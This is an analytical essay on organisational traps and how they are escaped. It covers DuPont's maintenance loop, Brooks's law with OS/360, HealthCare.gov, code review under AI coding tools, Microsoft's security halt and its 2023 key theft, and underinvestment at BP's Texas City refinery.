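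Managers often misread the early gain. Suppose they want six more productive hours a week from each employee. Employees find two by taking fewer breaks and four by cutting training and maintenance. Output rises as if everyone had put in six hours of extra effort, so managers overestimate the extra effort by a factor of three. This seems to confirm that people had been slacking. When output later declines, managers conclude that people are slacking again, and if they discover the shortcuts, they trust the workers even less.

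Workers can make this worse by hiding problems. At one company that Repenning and Sterman studied, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each of them hid defects, hoping that someone else's would be found first. Companies also tended to promote people who rescued late projects, while the work of people who had prevented trouble was less visible.

### A worked illustration

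An example with invented numbers shows why the trap is hard to notice. A plant's output is w × C, where w is the share of time that people spend producing and C is the plant's capability. They spend the rest on improvement. Each week C becomes 0.95C + 10(1 − w), so the plant loses 5% of its capability and gains some back from improvement work.

If people divide their time equally, capability settles at 100, because the weekly loss of 5 matches the weekly gain of 5. Output is then 50. If a manager raises w to 0.7, output first jumps to 70 because capability is still 100. But with less improvement work, capability gradually falls to 60 and output to 42. If the manager then returns w to 0.5, output first drops to 30 and takes months to recover.

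| Change in the share of time spent producing | First week | After 10 weeks | After 25 weeks | After 52 weeks | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.5 to 0.7 | 70 | 58.8 | 49.8 | 43.9 | 42 |
| Back from 0.7 to 0.5 | 30 | 38.0 | 44.5 | 48.6 | 50 |

Output stays above its old level of 50 for the first 25 weeks of pressure and averages about 63 over the first quarter, so a manager who reports quarterly has good evidence that the pressure worked. Output later falls by at most about 2% a week, and the manager can easily blame the decline on workers losing their enthusiasm. Reversing the decision looks like a mistake, because output averages only 35 over the next quarter, down from 42 before the reversal. Total output takes about 45 weeks to catch up with what the plant would have made if the manager had left things alone.

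This manager chooses w freely, but many managers have to meet a target. Suppose the plant must produce 48 a week and people spend whatever time is left on improvement. If capability starts above 80, it rises towards 120 and the target gets easier to meet. If it starts below 80, it falls without limit. A plant that starts at 70 meets its target for 26 weeks while improvement work shrinks to almost nothing, then misses it even with everyone producing all the time. During those 26 weeks, managers could see the problem in a record of skipped maintenance but not in weekly output.

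### How far the evidence supports the model

The evidence behind the model is narrow. Repenning and Sterman drew on more than a dozen case studies, but the theory first came from two improvement efforts at one carmaker. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (2002), the more detailed academic version, is a study of one firm. A simulation built from such cases can show that the explanation is consistent and that the loop could produce the decline, but it can't show how often organisations fall into the trap or rule out other reasons for their decline.

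Another reason is that managers may understand the trade-off and accept it. Cutting maintenance can make sense for an owner who expects to close or sell a plant, or for a manager who expects a promotion before the equipment fails. Teaching them about the loop wouldn't change either decision.

Many of the success stories also come from people with a stake in them. Ledet left DuPont and sold the game to other companies, and Paul Monus, who supplied much of the Lima data, had led the changes there. Pump failures and the sale of a refinery are harder to exaggerate than a change of attitude, but the estimate that Lima gained $43 million a year at a cost of $320,000 deserves caution. The four sites that Ledet and colleagues compare are too few to show what makes an improvement last. They considered whether it depended on line managers leading the change, but line managers' forums had also led it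 on the Andrew platform. They also considered whether expansion caused sites to lose their gains, but a refinery at Port Arthur, Texas, kept its gains through a huge expansion.

The best support for the model is that costs at Lima rose before they fell, as the model predicted and managers there expected. The differences among DuPont's plants are also hard to attribute to a general improvement in the industry, since costs rose at the plants without the programme.

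### When extra money breaks the loop

In the illustration, a plant with output stuck at 42 could hire outside workers equal to a fifth of its staff. If they all worked in production, output would rise to 54 for as long as the plant paid them, and capability would stay at 60. If they all worked on improvement, capability would rise to 100 and output to 70, without output dropping first. The plant could then let them go and keep an output of 50 if its own staff went back to spending half their time on improvement. Otherwise, output would fall to 42 again.

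In *Green, Simple, and Profitable*, Lyneis and Sterman studied a large private American university that seems to have needed more money for maintenance. About 90% of its maintenance work was responding to breakdowns and complaints. Its mechanics and managers knew that preventing breakdowns would be cheaper, and they kept a list of equipment to replace if funds ever became available. But senior administrators set a budget that barely covered urgent repairs.

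Lyneis and Sterman fitted a model to two and a half years of the university's repair records and simulated a large initial increase in budget and staff. The simulated managers kept the same rules for deciding which jobs to do first, but the backlog of faults still shrank. This freed people for more planned work, and the improvement continued after the extra staff had left. In the simulation, spending alone broke the loop, although a net saving might have taken up to six years. The university had not tried such an increase, and the model may not predict the next ten years correctly even though it reproduces the two and a half years of repairs.

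The money has to cover current breakdowns and planned work at once until breakdowns decline. Ye (2007), in *Improving Maintenance Operation through Transformational Outsourcing*, reached a similar view after comparing New Zealand paper mills that had outsourced their maintenance to the engineering company ABB. At the Kinleith mill, maintenance costs fell by 20% and output rose by 15% within about two years, with little capital investment, while the Tasman mill had less success. Ye stressed that a site needs spare resources to carry out improvements and should make improvements at a pace it can manage. Kinleith had also cut its workforce and negotiated a new labour agreement, so the case can't show how much the spare resources contributed.

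DuPont's high maintenance budget is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular plant needs more money. A plant may spend heavily because it neglected maintenance years earlier, and it may need to spend even more for a while to recover. Cutting its budget to match the industry leaders' would deepen the trap. Underinvestment can also be far more dangerous than it was at Lima, as the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery showed.

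## Adding people to software in trouble: OS/360 and HealthCare.gov

Although extra mechanics can free a struggling maintenance department to prevent breakdowns, adding programmers to a late software project can make it later. Frederick Brooks drew this conclusion about software in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), based on his experience managing OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers. More than 1,000 people worked on it at the peak, and it probably took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. IBM delivered it late and at several times the estimated cost. It needed more memory than planned and performed poorly until several releases after the first.

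### Why more programmers may not help

Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". One reason is that some work, especially debugging, has to happen in sequence, since finding one fault may depend on fixing another first. Newcomers also have to learn the technology and the plan, usually from someone who would otherwise be programming.

Coordination is the third difficulty. If every person's part has to fit with everyone else's, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who need to talk. Five people make 10 pairs and ten people make 45, so doubling the team more than quadruples the number of pairs. This is the worst case, and a team that divides its work into separate parts has fewer pairs who need to talk.

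In an example from *The Mythical Man-Month*, three programmers have four months for a job estimated at 12 person-months, but the first quarter takes them two months. If the rest of the estimate is right, nine person-months remain, and the three will finish five months after the job began. The manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them while the other two keep working, which leaves seven person-months of work. The five would then finish 4.4 months after the job began.

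That is still late, but earlier than if nobody had joined. Brooks nevertheless concludes that the team gains nothing from the new people, because it also has to divide the work again, loses some of what it had done and needs longer for testing. He doesn't put a figure on this extra work. It would have to come to three person-months for his conclusion to hold, as the right-hand column shows for two people who join after two months.

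| When two people join | Finish, counting only training | Finish, with three more person-months of disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.0 months | 5.0 months |
| After 2 months | 4.4 months | 5.0 months |
| After 3 months | 4.8 months | 5.4 months |
| After 4 months | 5.2 months | 5.8 months |

The job takes 15 person-months of work if nobody joins, 18 if new people need training, and 21 if they also disrupt the work. Adding people always increases the total work in this example, but it delays the project only if they join near the end or cause severe disruption.

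Simulations support this weaker version of the law. *The dynamics of software project staffing* (Abdel-Hamid, 1989) modelled a real project to test how far people and months were interchangeable. Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick concluded that adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive but doesn't always make it later. Wikipedia's *Brooks's law* quotes a similar finding that the project may still finish on time if enough of its schedule remains to absorb the newcomers and it isn't already fully staffed.

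Even so, in the simulations that Abdel-Hamid describes in *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation*, turnover, hiring and the time newcomers needed to settle in raised a project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60%. These simulations, like the DuPont team's model of a plant, depend on their assumptions.

Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification. McConnell (1999), a critic of the law, asks what "later" is being compared with. If the original estimate was less than half of what the job needed, the project would have been late with any number of people. QSM, a consultancy, found in its own project data that large teams did not take notably longer than average, and that adding staff to large projects had larger effects on quality and cost. Managers may have given the hardest projects the largest teams, so this is weak evidence that the extra people caused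 the poorer quality. But if they did, delivery dates alone would not show the harm to quality, which matters most for safety.

### Where OS/360's flaws came from

Brooks traced most of the flaws in OS/360's control program to the design period of 1964–65, when he was in charge. He thought one person, or a very few, should design a system and others should build it. He had seen this division work well on IBM's Stretch computer and on the System/360 hardware, and he blamed OS/360's troubles partly on his failure to use it there. His account is one manager's comparison of different kinds of project, but it suggests a cause that extra programmers would not have removed.

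A small team would have taken too long to build OS/360. Brooks calculated that 200 people would have needed 25 years. Ten exceptional programmers would have needed about ten years, even if each were seven times as productive as average and easier communication gave another sevenfold gain. The project therefore needed many people, and the question was how to organise them.

Brooks also wanted managers to reserve half the schedule for testing. Few of the projects he examined had planned for that much, but most ended up needing it. When a project fell behind, he advised managers to either set a realistic new date or openly cut features. Otherwise the team will quietly cut the work through "hasty design and incomplete testing", which is one way that rushing lets defects reach users.

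### HealthCare.gov before the launch

HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, had to open on a fixed date. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required the site for states that did not set up their own insurance marketplaces. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), an agency of the health department, managed the site's development. When CMS launched it on 1 October 2013, users immediately ran into outages and malfunctions.

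CMS had already committed a lot of money. According to California Healthline's *GAO*, a summary of press reports, the estimated cost of the site rose from $56 million in September 2011 to more than $209 million in February 2014, and the cost of the hub that exchanged data with other systems rose from $30 million to $85 million. Total spending reached nearly $840 million by March 2014. These figures include some of the repair costs because they run past the launch.

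*Healthcare.gov* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that CMS had started the project without effective planning or oversight. CMS did little to penalise its main contractor, refusing to pay only about $267,000 in requested fees, which GAO put at about 2% of the $12.5 million in fees the contractor received.

The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG, 2016) interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors for a case study of the project. It considered the lack of clear leadership the most critical failing. No one had a full view of the work and it was unclear who could make decisions, so decisions came late and CMS did not recognise how serious the problems were. CMS also spent so long on policy, and changed its requirements so often, that the contractors had little time to build the site.

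People warned that the project was in trouble, but CMS leaders resisted the bad news and never seriously considered a delay. By the last months they were scrambling for "minimal functionality" and making rushed corrections. The law required marketplaces to be operating by 1 January 2014, so CMS may have had some room to delay the October launch, though people would have had less time to buy insurance. More time alone might not have been enough when nobody was clearly in charge.

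A shortage of resources also contributed, first in the office that began the project and later at CMS, which struggled to secure future funding and keep key staff. The contracts attracted few bids. The large final bill can therefore hide shortages early in the project, when better planning would have been cheapest, much as DuPont's large maintenance budget hid earlier neglect.

### What repaired it

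CMS had HealthCare.gov working for large numbers of users within two months. Outside experts joined CMS and its contractors to form a larger technical team. The repair also addressed capacity shortages and set up backup systems in case of further breakdowns.

At the same time, CMS changed how everyone worked. Under a new project structure, the team measured the site's performance and concentrated on the most important faults. CMS staff and contractors worked as one group regardless of employer or job title, which they called being "badgeless". CMS also brought together policy and technical work, whose poor coordination had delayed the project for years.

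The order of events gives some support to the process explanation. HHS OIG reports that a lack of coordination hampered the first attempts to repair the site, and that the site improved after outside experts arrived and helped change how people worked. But the experts brought their own skill as well as new methods, so it is unclear which mattered more.

Extra capacity can help a site that fails because too many people are using it, but it can't fix a page that gives the wrong answer even when only one person is using it. HealthCare.gov had problems with both capacity and functions, so it probably needed software fixes as well as more capacity. CMS did both together, so their effects are hard to separate.

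The inspector general's account is also limited because people who have just rescued a project may give too much credit to whatever they did differently. For example, the study's summary lists "ruthless prioritization", the policy of cutting planned features to concentrate on the most important ones, among the reasons for the recovery. However, its chronology places the policy in the period from April 2014, four months after the main repair. The policy may have grown out of earlier habits, but the formal change came too late to explain the first two months.

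In that later period, CMS also tested new functions extensively and delayed any that weren't ready, whereas before the launch it had kept to the planned date despite clear signs of trouble. This is better evidence of a lasting process change than the emergency repair, because public attention during the repair gave everyone a reason to cooperate.

Getting the website to work did not fix the way CMS managed its contractors, and contract costs remained hard to control. In January 2014 CMS gave another company a $91 million contract to continue the work, and by June the cost had passed $175 million, partly because of new requirements. GAO noted that important functions were still unavailable and warned of trouble in later enrolment periods.

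The rescue does not necessarily contradict Brooks's law, even though CMS added people to a late project and the project recovered. The outsiders were experts and may have needed less training than ordinary recruits. Repairing a running site can also be easier to divide than designing a new one, because different people can work on different faults. And Brooks's warning applies most strongly when managers simply add people to the existing structure, but CMS did more than that.

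### More code from AI tools

AI coding tools let a company produce more software without recruiting and training new programmers, which avoids some of the problems Brooks described, but the extra code still needs checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it makes the change part of the product.

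The company reached the goal in ten months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The AI tools probably did not cause all of the increase. After allowing for company-wide changes, He and colleagues' main estimate was that AI use at April 2026 levels multiplied pull requests per developer by 1.46, and some of their other methods gave smaller effects. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers had not met the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

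Reviewing did not keep up. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

| Measure | Before the target or early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

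The company kept changes moving mainly by sending fewer of them through careful human review. Among changes that still got a commented review, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from about 63 hours before the surge. As in the capability trap, managers' chosen output figure improved while the work that protected quality came under strain.

None of this led to an obvious jump in defects. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, once He and colleagues accounted for how busy those developers were. The results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

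The merge and revert rates are much weaker evidence that the software was as safe as before. The merge rate shows how many changes got through review, and its meaning changes when the reviewers change. A revert happens only after someone notices a problem, so the revert rate misses defects that nobody has found. He and colleagues acknowledge that these rates don't measure defects, incidents or how easy the code will be to maintain.

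The number of reverts can also grow while their share of pull requests stays stable or falls. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer's reverts rose by 40% while all pull requests rose by 80%, so reverts became a smaller share of the work.

The formula for escaped defects shows how this could happen. Suppose a developer used to make 100 defects and now makes 209 in the same amount of time, in line with the growth in output. Suppose also that a commented human review catches half the defects, an AI review catches 40%, approvals without comment catch none, and the reviews are independent. At the company's review rates, the number of escaped defects rises from 74 to 124, although the share escaping falls from 74% to 59%. The AI reviews would have to catch about 75% of defects to keep the number from rising. These catch rates are invented, and nobody has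 measured the real ones at this company.

Code review has also become less detailed at other organisations, which may be more typical than one company with unlimited AI budgets. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public and other code repositories from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI involvement throughout the period, while the rate for changes made with AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for the others. Organisations that build AI systems were giving each line of code less human attention, although shorter comments on cleaner code could explain some of the decline.

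## Microsoft's security halt of 2002 and its return to the problem in 2023

When code review falls behind, a company can stop writing new code until the reviewers catch up. Microsoft did this with Windows for about two months in early 2002, and by 2004 it had turned the work its engineers did during the halt into a permanent process for writing secure software. In 2023, however, hackers whom investigators link to the Chinese government used weaknesses in Microsoft's systems to get into the email of senior American officials.

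### The memo and the halt

Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* attributes the halt to attacks by programs that spread from one computer to another, such as I Love You, Code Red and Nimda. One such program infected more than 300,000 Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*.

Before the 2002 halt, Microsoft already had a central security team that trained engineers, built tools and tested products (Howard, 2000, *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative*). But product teams usually put features first. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted three security initiatives at Microsoft within a year, and thought the third had a better chance because it came from top management.

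That initiative began on 15 January 2002, when Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, sent a memo to all employees. He wrote that if they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". Michael Howard, a security specialist, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that Gates had recently spent two hours with him learning how security flaws work. In late 2001, the team building part of Microsoft's .NET software had already stopped other work to focus only on security until it was satisfied with the product. Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, said in CODE Magazine's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that this had worked well.

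In the last week of January, about four people trained all 8,500 people who contributed to Windows, in ten sessions in a room for 950. Lipner told DevX that from 1 February these contributors all stopped their usual work and concentrated on security. They first worked out how an attacker might reach each part of Windows, then reviewed and tested the code, and someone had to sign off on every file. Directions on Microsoft (2002) reported that the halt applied to the next version of Windows, which Microsoft released as Windows Server 2003.

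Published figures for the size of the halt differ. A New York Times report, quoted in USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002): “Trustworthy Computing”*, said 7,000 programmers would stop for February. Microsoft later gave figures of more than 11,000 engineers and ten weeks. The best-documented figures come from MCPmag's *Microsoft Exec Trustworthy Computing More than a Slogan* (2002), in which Lipner said about 8,500 employees had put in 1,400 to 1,500 work years in two months. These figures are consistent, since 8,500 people working for two months make about 1,417 work years.

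A Microsoft finance executive estimated the cost at $100 million, which Lipner thought was on the low side. He was probably right, because that is only about $69,000 per work year, which is little for an engineer's salary, benefits and office. The estimate also leaves out any sales Microsoft lost by releasing Windows later.

The halt came late for Windows Server 2003. Redmond Channel Partner's *Managing Expectations on Trustworthy Computing* (2003) pointed out that the product had already been in development for two years, so engineers were reviewing code they had written before security became a priority. Customers would also be using older products for years. TechSpective's *The Business World Owes a Lot to Microsoft Trustworthy Computing* (2014) described attacks that continued after the halt, including the SQL Slammer worm in 2003.

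A former Microsoft employee argues in *Microsoft Trustworthy Computing (TwC)* (2012) that the biggest change was permission to break backward compatibility. This needed no extra staff, and it let engineers fix a serious security flaw even if the fix stopped some customers' older programs from working. He says this had been the hardest struggle for the teams working on Windows XP and on SQL Server, Microsoft's database software.

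### The Security Development Lifecycle

During the halt, engineers crammed into two months the work they should have been doing throughout development. The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which Microsoft launched in July 2004, spread that work across a product's whole life. Lipner and Howard, who helped create the SDL, describe it in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005). Microsoft was then making it mandatory for software that handled personal data, ran in organisations or connected to a network.

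Microsoft's process started with a security course that engineers had to take every year, because graduates were more likely to have studied cryptography than the ordinary coding mistakes that let attackers in. Each product team also had an adviser, called a "security buddy", from the central security team from planning until release.

During design, the team does threat modelling. For each component, it lists what an attacker might want, how they could reach it, how likely they are to succeed and what would stop them. If a component receives file names over the network, for example, the team would ask what happens if a name is too long or points to a folder that the sender should not see. It might then limit the length of names, restrict who can connect or leave the component switched off unless a customer needs it. In the central team's opinion, threat modelling was the most valuable step,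 but they could not measure its value by counting bugs, because much of the benefit comes from preventing flaws before anyone writes them.

Microsoft banned its developers from using functions that often lead to security flaws, such as strcpy, which copies text in the C programming language without checking that it fits. If a program has set aside 256 bytes for a file name and receives 300 characters, the extra characters overwrite neighbouring memory, and an attacker can sometimes use this to run their own instructions. Microsoft told developers to use replacements that check the available space, which prevents this whole class of mistake.

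Automated tools then read the code without running it and looked for known kinds of mistakes. Other tools fed the program malformed input to see whether it failed. This method, called fuzzing, often found errors that the code-reading tools had missed. People still had to review code by hand because the tools did not find everything. Using all three checks therefore found more errors than repeating any one of them would have.

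Two to six months before a product was complete, the central team carried out a Final Security Review. It interviewed the developers and looked again at bugs they had dismissed as harmless. It also checked whether newly discovered attacks on similar software would work on the product and, for major releases, tried to break in. Microsoft could not release the product without this review. Lipner and Howard say that the review was also meant to tell senior managers how well the product would withstand attack, and was not simply a pass or fail test. The reviewers could therefore delay a release, but managers probably made the final decision.

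If the reviewers found many flaws, the team was supposed to fix them and find out which earlier step had failed. When someone reported a flaw after release, Microsoft had to issue a fix, work out why its checks had missed the flaw and, if necessary, change its tools or training.

### What the vulnerability counts show

Howard told Microsoft's press office that Windows Server 2003 had 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year than Windows 2000, the previous server version. Lipner and Howard also report that Microsoft issued fewer security bulletins for SQL Server 2000 in the 24 months after a 2003 update than in the 24 months before it. The SQL Server team had held its own security push before that update. Lipner and Howard called the results encouraging but said it was too early for conclusive claims.

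Microsoft counted the bulletins itself. It also decided how serious each flaw was and when to publish a bulletin, and one bulletin can cover several flaws. It had no formal severity ratings when it released Windows 2000, so its staff rated the Windows 2000 bulletins later, when they already had a reason to want the counts to show a large improvement.

Safer settings may also account for part of the 63%. Microsoft shipped Windows Server 2003 with more features switched off, and a flaw in a feature that most customers never turn on may get a lower rating. Those customers were safer, but this doesn't show that developers were making fewer mistakes.

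The counts also depend on how hard people looked. Suppose Windows 2000 and the next version each had 1,000 serious flaws. If researchers found 5% of them in the first year for Windows 2000 but only 2% for the next version, the count would fall by 60%, from 50 to 20, without any improvement. But the attacks of 2001 probably made researchers more interested in Windows, which would make the fall more impressive. SQL Server is a fairer comparison in one respect, because it was the same product before and after the update, though researchers might have found its easier flaws before the update.

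Fuzzing can avoid this problem, since a researcher can run the same number of tests on an old version and a new one. In Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, Lipner cites fuzz tests by Dan Kaminsky, an outside researcher, that showed a significant reduction in vulnerabilities. These tests are better evidence than the bulletins, although Lipner chose which ones to cite.

In 2026 Microsoft began using a system of more than 100 AI agents to look for flaws in its code, and the number of fixes rose sharply, which shows how much search effort matters. The totals below come from Microsoft's monthly figures in ITHome's *微软回应称 Win11 安全未恶化，只是 AI 找出了更多漏洞* (2026).

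| Flaws fixed in Windows | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January to June | 384 | 490 |
| July to October | 362 | 2,495 |

Microsoft says that the count rose sevenfold in a year because it is finding more of the flaws in Windows, not because Windows has become less secure. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that the fall in the count in 2003 is not enough on its own to show that Windows had become more secure. The surge suggests, too, that a great many flaws had got past the SDL's checks.

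Counting the flaws that attackers use avoids some of these difficulties. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws by October 2026, while the US government had added only 26 Microsoft flaws that year to its list of those known to have been exploited. The list omits flaws used only in attacks nobody has noticed, but it doesn't grow just because Microsoft searches harder.

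The evidence makes it likely that Windows became more secure after 2002, though probably not by exactly 63%. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the halt, because Windows Server 2003 went through both the halt and most of the steps that became the SDL.

### The stolen key

The 2023 intrusion affected Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. When someone signs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The email service checks the signature before it opens the mailbox, so anyone who has the key can forge tokens that the service accepts.

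The hackers had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook email. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel called the Cyber Safety Review Board, explains why the key still worked. Microsoft had intended to retire it in March 2021. But the company replaced its consumer keys by hand, and after this led to a major outage that year, it stopped replacing them altogether. It had no system to warn staff that a key was too old.

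A consumer key should not have opened an organisation's mailboxes. Microsoft had provided a single list of the keys for consumer and business accounts because customers asked for one, but it did not properly update the software that checked tokens. As a result, some services, including email, accepted a consumer key for a business account.

The hackers used forged tokens to get into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, because it had written its own alert and paid for a premium service that recorded mailbox access.

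Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft of the key without finding the answer. In September 2023 it said that the key had probably leaked in a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realised that it had no evidence that such a file contained the key, but did not publish a correction until March 2024.

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate", and that the company had drifted from the principles in Gates's memo. Other cloud companies had better protection. Google, for example, rebuilt its identity system after hackers broke in in 2009, so that it kept a record of the tokens it issued, which makes forgeries easier to reject. The Board learned about these protections largely from the companies that had them, so their accounts may have been flattering. But Microsoft's system for business accounts already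 replaced its keys automatically, so the company knew how to solve that part of the problem.

### Why a famous process was not enough

A lack of knowledge is therefore a poor explanation for Microsoft's failure to replace the key. The company as a whole was not short of money, although the people responsible for consumer accounts may have been short of staff. The Board found that Microsoft had given too little priority to investing in security, which is a matter of how it divided its money.

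The SDL was a poor fit for part of the problem. Microsoft had designed it mainly for products released in versions, with a review before each release. Such a review could not catch a decision made years later to stop replacing keys in a running service. The consumer identity system was also more than 20 years old, so its original design probably predated the SDL.

The token-checking fault is harder to excuse in this way. It was a design flaw, and threat modelling should have led someone to ask what would happen if a consumer key signed a token for a business account. It is unclear whether anyone applied the SDL to that change.

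Microsoft's decision to stop replacing keys looks more like decay. The company had a clumsy safeguard, replacing keys by hand, and dropped it when it caused outages. As with DuPont's postponed maintenance, the benefit was immediate, while the risk went unnoticed for two years.

Commercial pressure probably contributed too. Microsoft charged extra for the records that exposed the intrusion, and the Board advised it to consider putting new features second until security had improved substantially. But Microsoft seems to have stopped replacing keys because it feared another outage, which its customers would also have wanted to avoid. Pressure to build new features better explains why it still hadn't automated key replacement by 2023. Decay and the SDL's limits together explain the failure most convincingly, because a process built around releases gave Microsoft little chance to notice a safeguard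 lapsing between them.

### The Secure Future Initiative

In November 2023 Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative. Mynavi News' *Microsoftが新しいセキュリティ改善案「Secure Future Initiative」を発表* (2023) lists the initiative's first commitments: to update the SDL, use automated code analysis on all of Microsoft's commercial products, manage identity in one consistent way and halve the time to fix flaws in its cloud services. Two months later, Microsoft disclosed that Russian hackers had broken into its corporate email.

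Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) says the company had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on its Secure Future Initiative for 11 months. That is about 31,000 work years, more than 20 times the work done during the 2002 halt, although the initiative covers the whole company, not just Windows. Microsoft also made security part of employees' performance evaluations, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says that it is making progress in its Secure Future Initiative*, and in May 2024 it said part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on meeting security goals. Its technical changes included better protecting its signing keys and removing 5.75 million tenants, the separate accounts that organisations hold in its cloud.

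Microsoft's latest update, the *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), says that three objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. The initiative had 28 objectives in April 2025, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025). If it still has 28, ten are in none of those groups.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) adds that phishing-resistant sign-in methods cover 99.97% of its users and their devices, and that the company has shut down 1.4 million unused apps. These changes should make intrusions harder. But the figures are Microsoft's own, and they measure how widely it has applied its safeguards rather than how often attackers still get past them.

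Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects Microsoft's claim that SFI is the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history, because the company did not halt development of its main products as it had in 2002. A halt suited the 2002 problem better, because thousands of engineers needed the same training and were working on a product that Microsoft had not yet released. After 2023, much of the work was in services already in use, where different teams had to replace old systems and remove unused accounts over several years. Two months without new features could not have finished that work, though giving features a lower priority, as the Board advised, might have freed people to do it sooner.

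The halt of 2002 gave engineers time to find flaws, and it also got everyone who worked on Windows to try threat modelling and security review at once, with enough support from senior management to overcome objections about schedules. The SDL then made these methods routine in later products. If Microsoft had gone back to its old way of working in April 2002, its developers would probably have made the same kinds of mistake in the next version and needed another halt to find them. AI developers that paused training or testing in 2026 face the same risk. Microsoft kept the new methods going by requiring training every year and a security review before each release, but it had no comparable routine to make sure that someone replaced the 2016 key.

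## Where too little money was a cause: Texas City and OpenSSL

Microsoft knew how to replace its old signing key and could afford to do it. By contrast, staff at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, had spent years asking for people, equipment and training that managers would not pay for. On 23 March 2005, an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180.

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operators were restarting a unit after a month of maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. The level indicator showed about 8 feet and falling when the real level was 158 feet. A separate alarm failed, and the glass for checking the level by eye was too dirty to read. The tower overflowed, and its relief valves sent the liquid to a drum whose stack opened into the air. The liquid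 shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited. Everyone who died was in or near temporary office trailers, the closest of which was 121 feet from the drum.

### What the refinery went without

Amoco owned the Texas City refinery until it merged with BP in 1999. In 2002 BP analysts found that capital spending there had fallen by 84% between 1992 and 2000, and that maintenance spending had fallen by 41% during the 1990s. They blamed the maintenance cuts for the equipment's poor condition. After the merger, BP's head office also ordered its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%. The leader of one refinery thought this was unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City cut nearly that much.

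The cuts reduced staffing in the control room and the training department. In 1999 the refinery combined two operators' jobs into one, and it later added a third unit to that job. BP assessed that running all three units in normal conditions took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, and a startup needs far more attention than normal running. The operator on duty that day had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. The training department that served the refinery and BP's neighbouring plants had shrunk from 28 people to eight.

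People had asked for much of what was missing.

| What they proposed | What managers did |
|---|---|
| 1993: replace the open stacks with flares, as part of a $400 million project | Amoco did not fund the project |
| 1999 and 2001: have a second control-room operator for startups | Brought one in only for certain stages |
| From 2000: buy simulators to train operators for emergencies | Refused, mainly because of the cost |
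| 2002: consider a flare line big enough to serve this unit too | Chose a smaller line and saved $150,000 |
| Late 2004: drop a planned 25% cut in the 2005 capital budget | Restored less than half of the cut |

The explosion caused losses of more than $1.5 billion, over 10,000 times the $150,000 saved. But the $150,000 was only the saving on a narrower pipe, and connecting the unit to a flare would have cost more. Managers also made the choice without knowing which of the refinery's many hazards would cause a disaster.

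Texas City's maintenance spending rose by 33% in 2003–04, but much of the increase went to breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. A comparison showed that the refinery was spending more than similar ones, so its managers set a goal of cutting maintenance spending by 25%. Yet its equipment was out of service more of the time than at any other Gulf Coast refinery. The managers were treating the cost of earlier neglect as waste. At BP's former refinery in Lima, by comparison, costs had risen before they fell.

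### The misleading injury rate

BP judged safety at Texas City mainly by how often workers got hurt. That rate mostly reflects common accidents such as falls, and it can improve while the risk of an explosion grows. Process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases, depends on equipment such as working alarms and pipes in good condition.

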